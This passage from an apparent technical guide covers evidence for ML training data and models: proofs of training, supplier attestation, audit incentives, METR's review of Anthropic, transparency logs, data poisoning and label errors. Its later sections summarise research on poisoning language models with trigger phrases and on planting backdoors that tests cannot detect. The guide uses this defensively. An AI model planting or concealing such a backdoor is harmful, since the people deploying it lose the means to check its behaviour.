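At 15 minutes a step, proving 100,000 steps of VGG-11 training one after another would take almost three years. By comparison, Laminator's attestation of a complete VGG-11 training run added 1.18 seconds. Proving fine-tuning is closer to practical, since 1,000 LoRA steps would take between one and a half and three days to prove. But a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long to prove as to run, and proving the pretraining of a large model still takes too much computation to be practical.

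Liang and colleagues' protocol, in the last row of the table, avoids this overhead by proving a model's test score instead. The auditor chooses what to measure, and the trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor reveals the test data, so the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The trainer then proves the resulting score. The proof contains no information about how the trainer obtained the weights, and Liang and colleagues caution that it is not a broader guarantee of a model's "safety, provenance, or fitness for a particular use". Their times are estimates based on measurements of individual operations on artificial inputs.

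These systems prove calculations on weights rounded to whole numbers or fixed precision. If the car runs a version with different rounding, the proof is about a slightly different detector. The argument then needs a further claim that the two behave alike, which could be supported, for example, by comparing them on the same test images.

### Which of the supplier's statements become checkable

The table shows how much support the best of these methods would give each statement in the pedestrian example if the supplier and the integrator used them throughout.

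| Statement | What hardware or a proof can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen cars recorded the images in three cities. | The metadata in the files name 14 cars and three cities. | Whether the cars were there |
| The supplier dropped blurred and near-duplicate frames. | A known filter, given these frames, kept exactly these images. | Whether the filter received every frame that the cars recorded |
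| Two annotators labelled each image. | The log contains labels from two accounts for every image. | Whether two people used the accounts and looked at the image |
| 99% of the labels are correct. | In a sample, 99% of the labels agree with a reference set. | Whether the reference set is right |
| Run 5127 trained the detector on release 3. | A known program read files with these hashes and produced these weights. | Whether the program does what its reviewers believe |
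| The detector misses 2.4% of pedestrians in the test set. | The detector misses 2.4% of the pedestrians that the test labels mark. | Whether the labels are right and the test set resembles the roads |

The methods help most with the filter and the training run, because both are computations from start to finish. The supplier could still produce the filter attestation now by rerunning the filter on the original frames in a TEE. But a rerun cannot establish where a car was in May 2025. Duddu and colleagues accept this limit and leave data provenance to outside certifiers. They also note that attestation guarantees that a computation took place, not that it was correct.

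*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves a related limit for computations that depend on answers from an outside source, such as a person's judgement or a physical experiment. No zero-knowledge method can work for all such computations, even if the prover and the verifier have much more time than the computation itself takes. If the source signs each answer, however, an efficient proof becomes possible.

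The supplier could apply this result by having each annotator sign their own labels. It could then prove to the integrator that the label file contains only signed labels, without revealing the annotators' names. The proof would still be valid if an annotator had signed a wrong label.

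## Judging the attesting party

Neither hardware nor a proof can confirm the supplier's statements about where its cars drove and how its staff worked, so the integrator has to judge whoever made those statements.

### Five questions for the supplier

The integrator can ask the same questions about any attesting party, in this order:

1. Could it observe the fact?
2. Is it competent to judge the fact?
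3. What does it gain from a favourable statement?
4. Who could catch a falsehood?
5. What would follow if someone did?

If a supplier could not have observed a fact, its attestation adds nothing, even if the supplier is honest, and the integrator need not ask the other questions. Whether the supplier could observe the fact and was competent to judge it matters mainly for honest mistakes, while the risk of dishonesty depends mainly on what the supplier would gain from a false attestation, whether it would be caught, and what would happen if it were.

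The supplier ran the cars and kept their position logs, so it could observe where and when it recorded the images. But if it paid a labelling company to annotate them, the supplier is only repeating that company's report when it states "two annotators per image", and the integrator should ask the company for its own statement. The same problem can occur within one organisation if the release manager who holds the signing key took "two annotators" from the project plan, which describes what people intended to do.

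A supplier's competence also varies from one statement to the next. A supplier that has handled millions of frames can tell whether one is blurred, but it may not know whether blurred frames matter to a detector it has never seen. Claiming that 99% of the labels are correct requires some statistical skill, because the figure depends on how the supplier drew its sample and what it counted as an error.

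An assessor can roughly estimate what the supplier would gain from a false statement. At €0.20 per image, a second annotation pass over 400,000 images costs €80,000, which the supplier keeps if it skips the pass but reports having done it. It would gain almost nothing by misreporting the month in which a car drove.

Detection and consequences work together. For a supplier that cares only about money, a lie pays if

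*G* > *p* × *L*

where *G* is the gain, *p* is the probability that someone catches the lie, and *L* is the resulting loss, including refunds, damages and lost orders. With *G* at €80,000 and *p* at 5%, the loss would have to reach €1.6 million to remove the incentive. If the integrator can raise *p* to 50%, a loss of €160,000 is enough. Better checking is therefore often more practical than a severe penalty clause, which a small supplier might be unable to pay anyway. Few suppliers reason this coldly, and no penalty will stop an export script from picking up the wrong folder.

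| Statement | How the supplier would know | Gain if it is false | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen cars recorded the images in three cities. | Its own position logs | Little, unless the contract sets a minimum | Anyone who compares the scenes and position data with maps |
| It dropped near-duplicate frames. | It ran the filter. | It reaches 400,000 images with less driving. | The integrator, by searching for duplicates |
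| Two annotators labelled each image. | Reports from the labelling company | About €80,000 | The annotators, or an auditor with their original records |
| 99% of the labels are correct. | A check on its own sample | The integrator accepts the delivery and pays. | The integrator, by relabelling a random sample |
| The images suit the integrator's car. | It has no way to know. | A sale | The integrator, through its own tests |

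The integrator can accept the first statement after a light check. The double-annotation statement needs much more support, because the supplier knows it only secondhand and gains most from misstating it, and few people could contradict it. The integrator should disregard the last statement.

### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC 17000 classifies assessments by the assessor's relationship to the object being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the assessor provides the object or is itself the object. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user interest in the object, as a customer does. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. The standard calls a first-party attestation a "declaration", while "certification" is a form of third-party attestation.

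Strictly, these definitions apply to statements of conformity, but the same terms are useful for attestations more broadly. The supplier's statement about its images is first-party. If the integrator sends its own engineers to inspect the labelling, their report is second-party. A testing laboratory with no stake in the supplier or the car could provide a third-party report. The terms depend on the object being attested, so the integrator is a second party for the images but a first party for the detector it trains on them.

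A customer's inspection is not neutral either. The integrator's engineers want accurate labels, but if the project is already late, they also want to find the labels acceptable.

Functional safety standards, which cover systems that must work correctly to prevent harm, divide independence into finer grades. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, uses four grades for people who review safety work:

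| Grade | Who may carry out the review |
|---|---|
| I0 | The standard recommends the review but does not require it. Anyone who does it must not be the author. |
| I1 | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Someone from another team, who does not report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority over release |

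The required grade of independence rises with the danger. ISO 26262 rates hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, according to how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it and how easily a driver could avoid it. The overall functional safety assessment needs grade I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 builds on, specifies an independent person at its lowest safety level and an independent organisation at its highest. At the levels in between, the choice depends on factors such as how novel and complex the design is.

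Even I3 does not require a third party, since another department of the same company can qualify. Kobe Steel's quality assurance staff belonged to a separate department and still took part in the falsification. The wording of I3 still suggests three useful questions about any reviewer: who manages them, who controls their budget, and whether the person who wants to release the product can overrule them.

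### When the insider is the better source

Some facts are visible only briefly, and only to insiders. A driver may have deleted an hour of video because of a smeared lens, or a supervisor may have told annotators one afternoon to stop marking people behind glass. An auditor who arrives six months later can examine only the records that someone kept. A log the driver or supervisor made at the time is therefore better evidence of such facts than an outsider's later opinion, especially if the person who made it had no reason to lie.

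An independent attester is worth using, despite having less access, when the fact can still be checked afterwards and the insider has much to gain from a favourable answer. For example, a supplier's payment may depend on label accuracy, and because the images still exist, an outside team can relabel 2,000 of them without knowing anything about the supplier's working day. The two sources can also be combined if the supplier records who labelled each image and an outsider compares a random sample of those records with payroll data or interviews.

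### Self-attestation to the US government

The US government relied on first-party attestation for software on a large scale, then stopped requiring it. The policy followed the SolarWinds attack of 2020, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*. A presidential order in May 2021 led to a set of secure development practices drawn from a NIST framework. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-18, which required agencies to obtain self-attestations from software producers that they followed such practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later produced a common form for these attestations, and a companion memorandum, M-23-16, adjusted the rules.

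OMB rescinded both memoranda on 23 January 2026 and replaced them with M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Vought writes that the old policy neglected insecure hardware, diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and imposed "unproven and burdensome" accounting that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and they must write assurance policies that match their own risks. They may continue to use the attestation form, and their contracts may require a producer to supply a current software bill of materials (a list of a program's components) on request.

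SAFECode, an industry association for software security, disagreed about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, its executive director, Lipner, argues that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already and would produce records of this in the course of its work. Lipner writes that SAFECode's main concern had been that the form covered only some of the practices in the NIST framework.

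Neither side offers much evidence on whether the forms improved security. The memorandum calls the process "unproven" but gives no figures on costs or breaches. Lipner's point about cost is plausible for well-run companies, but a careless producer can sign the form as easily as a careful one. The producer could observe its own practices and was competent to describe them, so the policy did well on the first two questions. It was weaker on detection, because an agency that filed the form without asking for any underlying records would rarely discover a false answer.

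Lawyers disagree about the practical effect. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that the attestation requirement had created some uncertainty for contractors, while Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) expects its removal to create more, because each agency can now set its own terms. A vendor's sales to the US government no longer imply that it has completed the form. If a completed form exists, an assurance argument should cite it with its date and as a first-party statement about development practices. The form does not establish that a particular release is secure.

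### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

If self-attestation is weak on detection, a natural remedy is to bring in a third party. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how well that works when the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an outside firm each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

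The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

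The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half continued under the ordinary system. For the others, selected at random, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the plant no longer controlled the fee.
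3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The same colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants whose auditors worked under the old rules. The colleges' readings showed that 29% of the audits in this group falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particulates, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants exceeding the standard when the true figure was 59%.

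Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, a drop of 23 percentage points. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, they still found more truthful reporting at the plants where the client did not choose or pay the auditor and someone might check the auditor's work, so better auditors did not explain the difference.

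The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for instance, a plant could pay a well-paid auditor a little extra for a good report. They caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

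The effect measured on pollution readings may differ in size for dataset audits, but the conflict of interest is the same whenever a supplier chooses and pays its own auditor. The ordinary auditors in Gujarat were certified outside firms, and more than a quarter of their audits were false. Because third-party status alone is not enough, an argument that cites an independent audit of the labels should also state who chose the auditor, who paid, whether the fee covered the work, and whether anyone repeated part of the audit.

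The integrator could copy much of the Gujarat design. It could draw the auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, pay a fixed fee that covers the cost of relabelling, and have another team repeat 20% of the auditor's batches without saying which. If the auditor invents the results for one batch, there is a 20% chance that the other team repeats it. If it invents ten, the chance that at least one is repeated is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Visits should also be unannounced where possible. In Gujarat, the plants knew the date of each ordinary audit in advance and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. A labelling company could similarly assign its best annotators to the week of an announced inspection.

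### METR's work inside Anthropic

Sometimes an outsider can't check a claim without seeing confidential records. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a risk report that included an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Publicly, the company described the effect as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also called a factor above two plausible.

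METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version. It calculated from one of the company's main indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

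A reader of the public report could not have made this correction, because the more uncertain wording was in the private report. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR also received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

Outsiders need a company's private document to find that its private estimate is less certain than its public one. They need less access to find faults in its reasoning. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. METR's objections included the small sample and the framing of a staff survey, which an expert can often judge from a description of the method.

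METR's access came with a limit on what it could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

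The redactions matter because the remaining evidence is consistent with a wide range of estimates. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Brinsa reports that METR's main benchmark analysis gave a factor of about 1.9, but that other assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader can examine the benchmark analysis but not the private evidence that METR combined with it. METR acknowledged that this left readers relying on its judgement more than it would have liked.

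A UK House of Commons committee tried to obtain the missing evidence. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish something is not a good reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. Safety assessors can make the same distinction, because a supplier that will not publish its annotation logs may still let the assessor read them under a confidentiality agreement.

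METR's independence is also in dispute. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this kind of work, though companies provide it with access and free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its criteria and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR and Anthropic are too close. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom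 regulators place in banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks.

METR criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports within six months, which is some evidence that it does not simply repeat what the company wants. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR does not depend on Anthropic for fees, but it does depend on the company for access, and an evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to be tactful.

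A veto is worse for readers than redaction because a vetoed report leaves no trace. If a supplier commissions ten audits and suppresses the three unfavourable ones, its customers see seven good results. Anthropic held a veto over an earlier, lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions. An integrator that commissions an audit of its supplier should rule out a veto in the contract and let the auditor disclose what kinds of evidence the supplier removed and which conclusions rest on that evidence. The integrator can then present those conclusions as the auditor's judgement, not as results that the assessor can check.

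### Transparency logs

Another way to make a false statement riskier is to ensure that its author cannot later withdraw it or deny having made it. A transparency log does this. In the design by Birkholz and colleagues, the supplier's statement would pass through these steps:

1. The supplier signs the statement and submits it to the service that runs the log.
2. The service checks the submission against its registration policy, which might list the suppliers it accepts, and adds the statement to the log.
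3. The service issues a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log.
4. The integrator checks the supplier's signature and the receipt. It needs the service's public key for this, but no connection to the service.
5. Auditors read the log and check that it is consistent, so that nobody has removed an entry or shown different versions to different people.

Many logs keep the receipt short by hashing their entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value remains. Gan and Ghodsi's system does the same with blocks of a model file. The hashes form a tree, and to prove that an entry is included, the service needs to supply only one neighbouring hash per level. A log with a million entries has about 20 levels, so a proof using SHA-256 takes about 640 bytes. The integrator combines these hashes with the hash of the supplier's statement, and the result must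 equal the final value that the service signed. If the service showed the integrator and another customer different versions of the log, the final values would differ, and the two customers could discover this by comparing them.

Birkholz and colleagues liken registration to notarisation. The service confirms that a submission meets its policy but treats the contents as opaque, and the supplier may encrypt them. A receipt is therefore not evidence that the service checked the number of annotators. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency does not prevent issuers from being dishonest or compromised, but holds them accountable. The supplier cannot quietly replace "two annotators" with "one or two annotators" after a customer complains. If it tells one customer that two people labelled each image and another customer that only one did, anyone who can read both entries has signed proof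 of the contradiction.

### Who claims, who believes and who can check

Accountability requires someone who can recognise a false statement. The *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for the widely used log program Trillian, defines roles that help establish whether such a person exists. A claimant makes a claim in a signed statement. A believer relies on the claim to do something it would not do if the claim were false. A verifier can tell whether the claim is true and reports false claims to an arbiter, who can act against the claimant. An organisation may hold more than one role or share a role with others.

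The model comes from the certificates that identify websites. A certificate authority claims that the owner of a domain authorised it to issue a certificate, and a browser relies on that claim to open a secure connection. Only the domain's owner knows whether it gave permission. Before public logs existed, the owner might never have seen a false certificate, because the authority could issue it to an attacker who used it against a few victims. With a log, the owner can search for every certificate issued for its domain and report any it did not request. The browser's maker is the arbiter and can stop accepting certificates from the authority that issued the false one.

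The table compares this case with the supplier's statement and with an example from transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system*, in which a server distributes code modules for the Go programming language.

| Role | Website certificate | Go module | Double annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Certificate authority | Server that distributes modules | Image supplier |
| Claim | The domain's owner authorised this certificate. | This version of the module always has this hash. | Two annotators labelled each image. |
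| Believer | Browser | Software that downloads the module | Integrator |
| Who can check | The domain's owner | Anyone who reads the log | Annotators, and anyone with access to the original records |

Anybody can search the log for two Go module entries with the same name and version but different hashes. Only one party can check the certificate, but it has a strong interest in doing so. A stranger who reads the log entry for double annotation learns only that the supplier made the statement. The integrator can read the entry too, but can't confirm it from the label file, which contains one final label for each pedestrian and doesn't record how many people annotated it.

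Trillian therefore requires that a claim be falsifiable, meaning that somebody could show it to be wrong. Logging a claim that nobody can check adds little. In the earlier inequality, the log makes it harder for the supplier to escape the loss *L* by denying what it said, but the probability *p* that anyone catches the lie stays close to zero, and so does the product *pL*. The log entry would still establish when the supplier made the statement and in what words. That could become useful if a former employee came forward years later, but it doesn't help with the decision the integrator has to make now.

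Trillian's rule for a compound claim is that the verifiers must between them be able to check every part. Suppose the supplier logs "two annotators labelled each image, and 99% of the labels are correct". The integrator can test the 99% figure by relabelling a sample, but can't tell from the labels whether two annotators labelled each image, because one careful annotator could have produced the same labels.

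The timing of the check also matters. Under a strategy that Trillian calls "trust but verify", the believer acts first and somebody checks later. Under "verify before use", the believer waits for the check. Browsers use the first strategy because users would not wait a day for a page to load, and because a browser's maker can withdraw trust from an authority through an update. The integrator could reasonably use "trust but verify" for an early experiment, which it can repeat if the supplier's statement turns out to be false. It should verify before use when it trains the detector that will go into cars, because discovering a false statement later might mean a recall, or the discovery might come after an accident.

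The integrator can also ask the supplier to make its claim of double annotation checkable. Each evening, the annotation tool could send the log a hash of that day's records, so that managers could not rewrite them before an audit without detection. The supplier could also let annotators see how many images are credited to them and report errors directly to the integrator. With 40 annotators and two passes over 400,000 images, the average would be 20,000 each. If the supplier had skipped the second pass and invented the missing entries, people who had labelled about 10,000 images would see twice that number credited to them. The supplier could still credit the extra work to annotators who do not exist, much as AOG Technics invented its quality managers, so the integrator would also need to compare the annotator accounts with the payroll.

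## Evidence that data are clean and representative

Integrity evidence provides almost no information about whether the supplier's images are fit for training. A supplier that signs every delivery will produce a valid signature whether the data are good or bad. A successful check is about equally probable in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Data requirements in the AMLAS guidance

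*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes how to build a safety argument for a machine-learning component. Developers who follow it write requirements for their data under four headings.

| Heading | What the requirement specifies | Example in AMLAS | Possible check on release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data must match the conditions of use | The camera positions in the data represent those on the vehicle. | Compare the cameras on the supplier's 14 cars with the integrator's own. |
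| Completeness | Which measurable kinds of variation the data must cover | Samples come from all times of day and from several kinds of light. | Count the images for each combination of conditions. |
| Accuracy | How well labels must match reality | Annotators mark each pedestrian's position at the point closest to the roadway. | Relabel a random sample. |
| Balance | How the samples must be distributed | A model for detecting kidney failure learned from data that were 93.6% male, so a requirement on gender was missing. | Count children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothing. |

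In the data-quality claim, the accuracy requirement concerns the labels, while relevance, completeness and balance concern coverage of the conditions of use. None of the four covers deliberate poisoning, so the integrator has to add a requirement for it. Under AMLAS, security requirements belong in the safety argument only if they affect safety. This one clearly does, because poisoning could plant a hidden pattern that makes the detector ignore a pedestrian.

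AMLAS also separates the claim that the data meet the requirements from the claim that the requirements are good enough. An integrator that asks for 2,000 images of each road type and gets them has supported only the first claim, and still has to explain why 2,000 is enough.

### Poisoning before and after someone records a hash

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that a model learns something the attacker wants. The aim is often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. For example, if a detector has been trained to ignore anyone carrying a particular symbol, that symbol is the trigger.

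Hashes prevent some poisoning. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two attacks on datasets collected from the web, though they knew of no real case at the time. One attack exploits datasets that consist only of web addresses and captions. Users download the images themselves, perhaps years after the curator collected the addresses, and anyone who has since bought an expired domain can serve different images from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, would have cost $60. If the curator recorded a hash of each image at collection, the user's software can detect the substitution and discard the image. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted such hashes.

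Harmless changes also alter a hash, so this protection can reject usable data. Carlini and colleagues compared a dataset first downloaded in 2018 with the images at the same web addresses in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode images, so most of the other changes were probably harmless, but a user who required matching hashes would have lost 62% of the images still online.

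In the other attack, the attacker poisons the data before anyone records a hash. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, which many developers use to train language models. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when a snapshot would copy a given article, so an attacker could make a malicious edit just beforehand. Volunteers might soon reverse the edit, but the snapshot would keep it permanently. By a cautious estimate, an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The snapshot would still match its hash, because the altered text was already there when the hash was recorded. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until trusted moderators had corrected it.

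The supplier's images came from its own cars, so neither attack applies to them directly. But the developer of the pretrained weights may well have used images from the web, and the integrator has no record of which ones.

### The amount of poison an attack needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, at every size tested from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Researchers used to express poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that attacks become harder as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the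 smallest, and 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of their training text.

A claim that "99.9% of the items are clean" is therefore weak evidence against poisoning. In a dataset of 400,000 images, up to 400 could still be bad. The figure of 250 may not apply to other systems, because Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of behaviours in language models. An image detector may need more or fewer poisoned items. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. In one of their smaller experiments, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

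Later studies differ on how model size affects whether poisoning survives further training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data of language models and then trained them further on clean data. The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. The poisoned models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of those of clean models, so capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that later training removed more of the effect in larger models. About 40% remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. That experiment shifted a model's general preferences without a hidden trigger, and its models were mostly smaller, which may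 explain the difference.

The rule about absolute numbers has exceptions too. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of poisoning whose success depended on the percentage of poisoned data. An author should therefore cite neither a low percentage nor a low count as proof of safety.

### Filters and human inspectors

Software can search a dataset for poison, but a filter that sounds accurate may be of little use when poison is rare. Suppose a dataset of 10 million items contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of clean items. Removing every flagged item would discard about 100,000 clean items along with about 248 poisoned ones, and two or three poisoned items would remain. Training data for language models can run to trillions of words and word fragments. At that scale, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), even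 extremely accurate filters miss some poison, and in realistic conditions they also discard enough good data to harm the model.

Some data poisoning leaves no visible sign in any single item. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences against such an attack. The defences filtered or rewrote the data, and some were given a full description of the attack, but none reliably stopped it.

How well people can spot poisoned images depends on what the attacker changed. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) found that people were good at noticing poisoned images with wrong labels, and much better at it than software. When the attacker had altered only the pixels and left a correct label, people did hardly better than chance. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same research that 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images.

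Many detection tools need a reference set of images known to be clean, but inspectors who miss most altered images cannot guarantee that a set is clean. In a test by Zeng and colleagues, one detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when all 100 of its reference images were clean, but 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

Han and colleagues instead give their software a small set of examples that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images, the software found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in attacks without a trigger, and discarded less than 2% of the training data. The set must include confirmed poisoned images, so the method could help only an integrator that has already discovered an attack and wants to find the remaining poisoned images.

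### Backdoors that testing cannot reveal

If the data are hard to check, the integrator can test the finished model instead, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such tests have a limit. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company can return a model that scores well on every test but approves any application after a tiny, secret change to its details.

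"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two kinds of backdoor construction. The first works on any model and uses a digital signature scheme, so that only someone with the secret key can prepare an input that activates the backdoor. A tester who can submit inputs but not look inside the model has no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored and original models give different outputs. The second hides the backdoor even from a tester who can read all the weights and the training data. In this construction, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

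The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The attacker trains the model. A supplier that only delivers images is not in a position to use these methods.
- Certain mathematical problems, mostly of the kinds used in cryptography, are too hard to solve in practice.
- The tester has realistic computing power.
- If the tester can read the weights, the proof covers only simple networks built on random features. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes these as single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and extends the approach to multi-layer classifiers.

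*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since proved a stronger result for some deep networks. No test can reliably tell the backdoored model from one without the backdoor, however much computing power the tester has. The backdoor lets its owner make very different inputs produce nearly the same output. The proof requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, and later layers that stretch or shrink differences only within certain limits. Most image detectors learn their first layer, so the proof does not cover them directly. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the secret key could produce misleading inputs at least as powerful as the owner's.

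These results show that clean data does not guarantee a clean model. In both of the constructions whose backdoors cannot be detected by inspecting the weights, the training data can be exactly what the customer specified, so a perfect audit of the dataset would find nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or require proof that the trainer generated them properly, and combine this with verification of the training itself. The integrator can do this for run 5127 by choosing the seed and keeping it with the source code, but not for the pretrained weights, which somebody else has already trained. It can report which backdoor tests it ran on those weights and that they found nothing, but its confidence that no backdoor exists has to come mainly from what it knows about the developer.

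### Label errors in well-known datasets

Ordinary mistakes are far more common than attacks. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten datasets used to compare models. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five people reviewed each flagged item, or each item in a sample of them for the two largest datasets. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with the existing label. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (sketches). These are minimum figures because nobody checked the items that the software had not flagged.

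Northcutt and colleagues found a label error rate of about 6% in the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports higher rates from two audits in which people relabelled the images, 15.7% under a relabelling from 2020 and 11.1% under one from 2026. The two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images. An error rate therefore depends on the rule for what counts as an error, and the integrator should write down its rule before checking starts.

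In object detection data, the most common error is a missing label. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people search four well-known datasets for every visible object, and at least 11 annotators judged each object. The table shows how many objects the original annotators left out, as a percentage of those they labelled. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the new annotators largely agreed.

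| Dataset | Missing objects, loose count | Missing objects, strict count |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI (street scenes) | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% | 2.4% |

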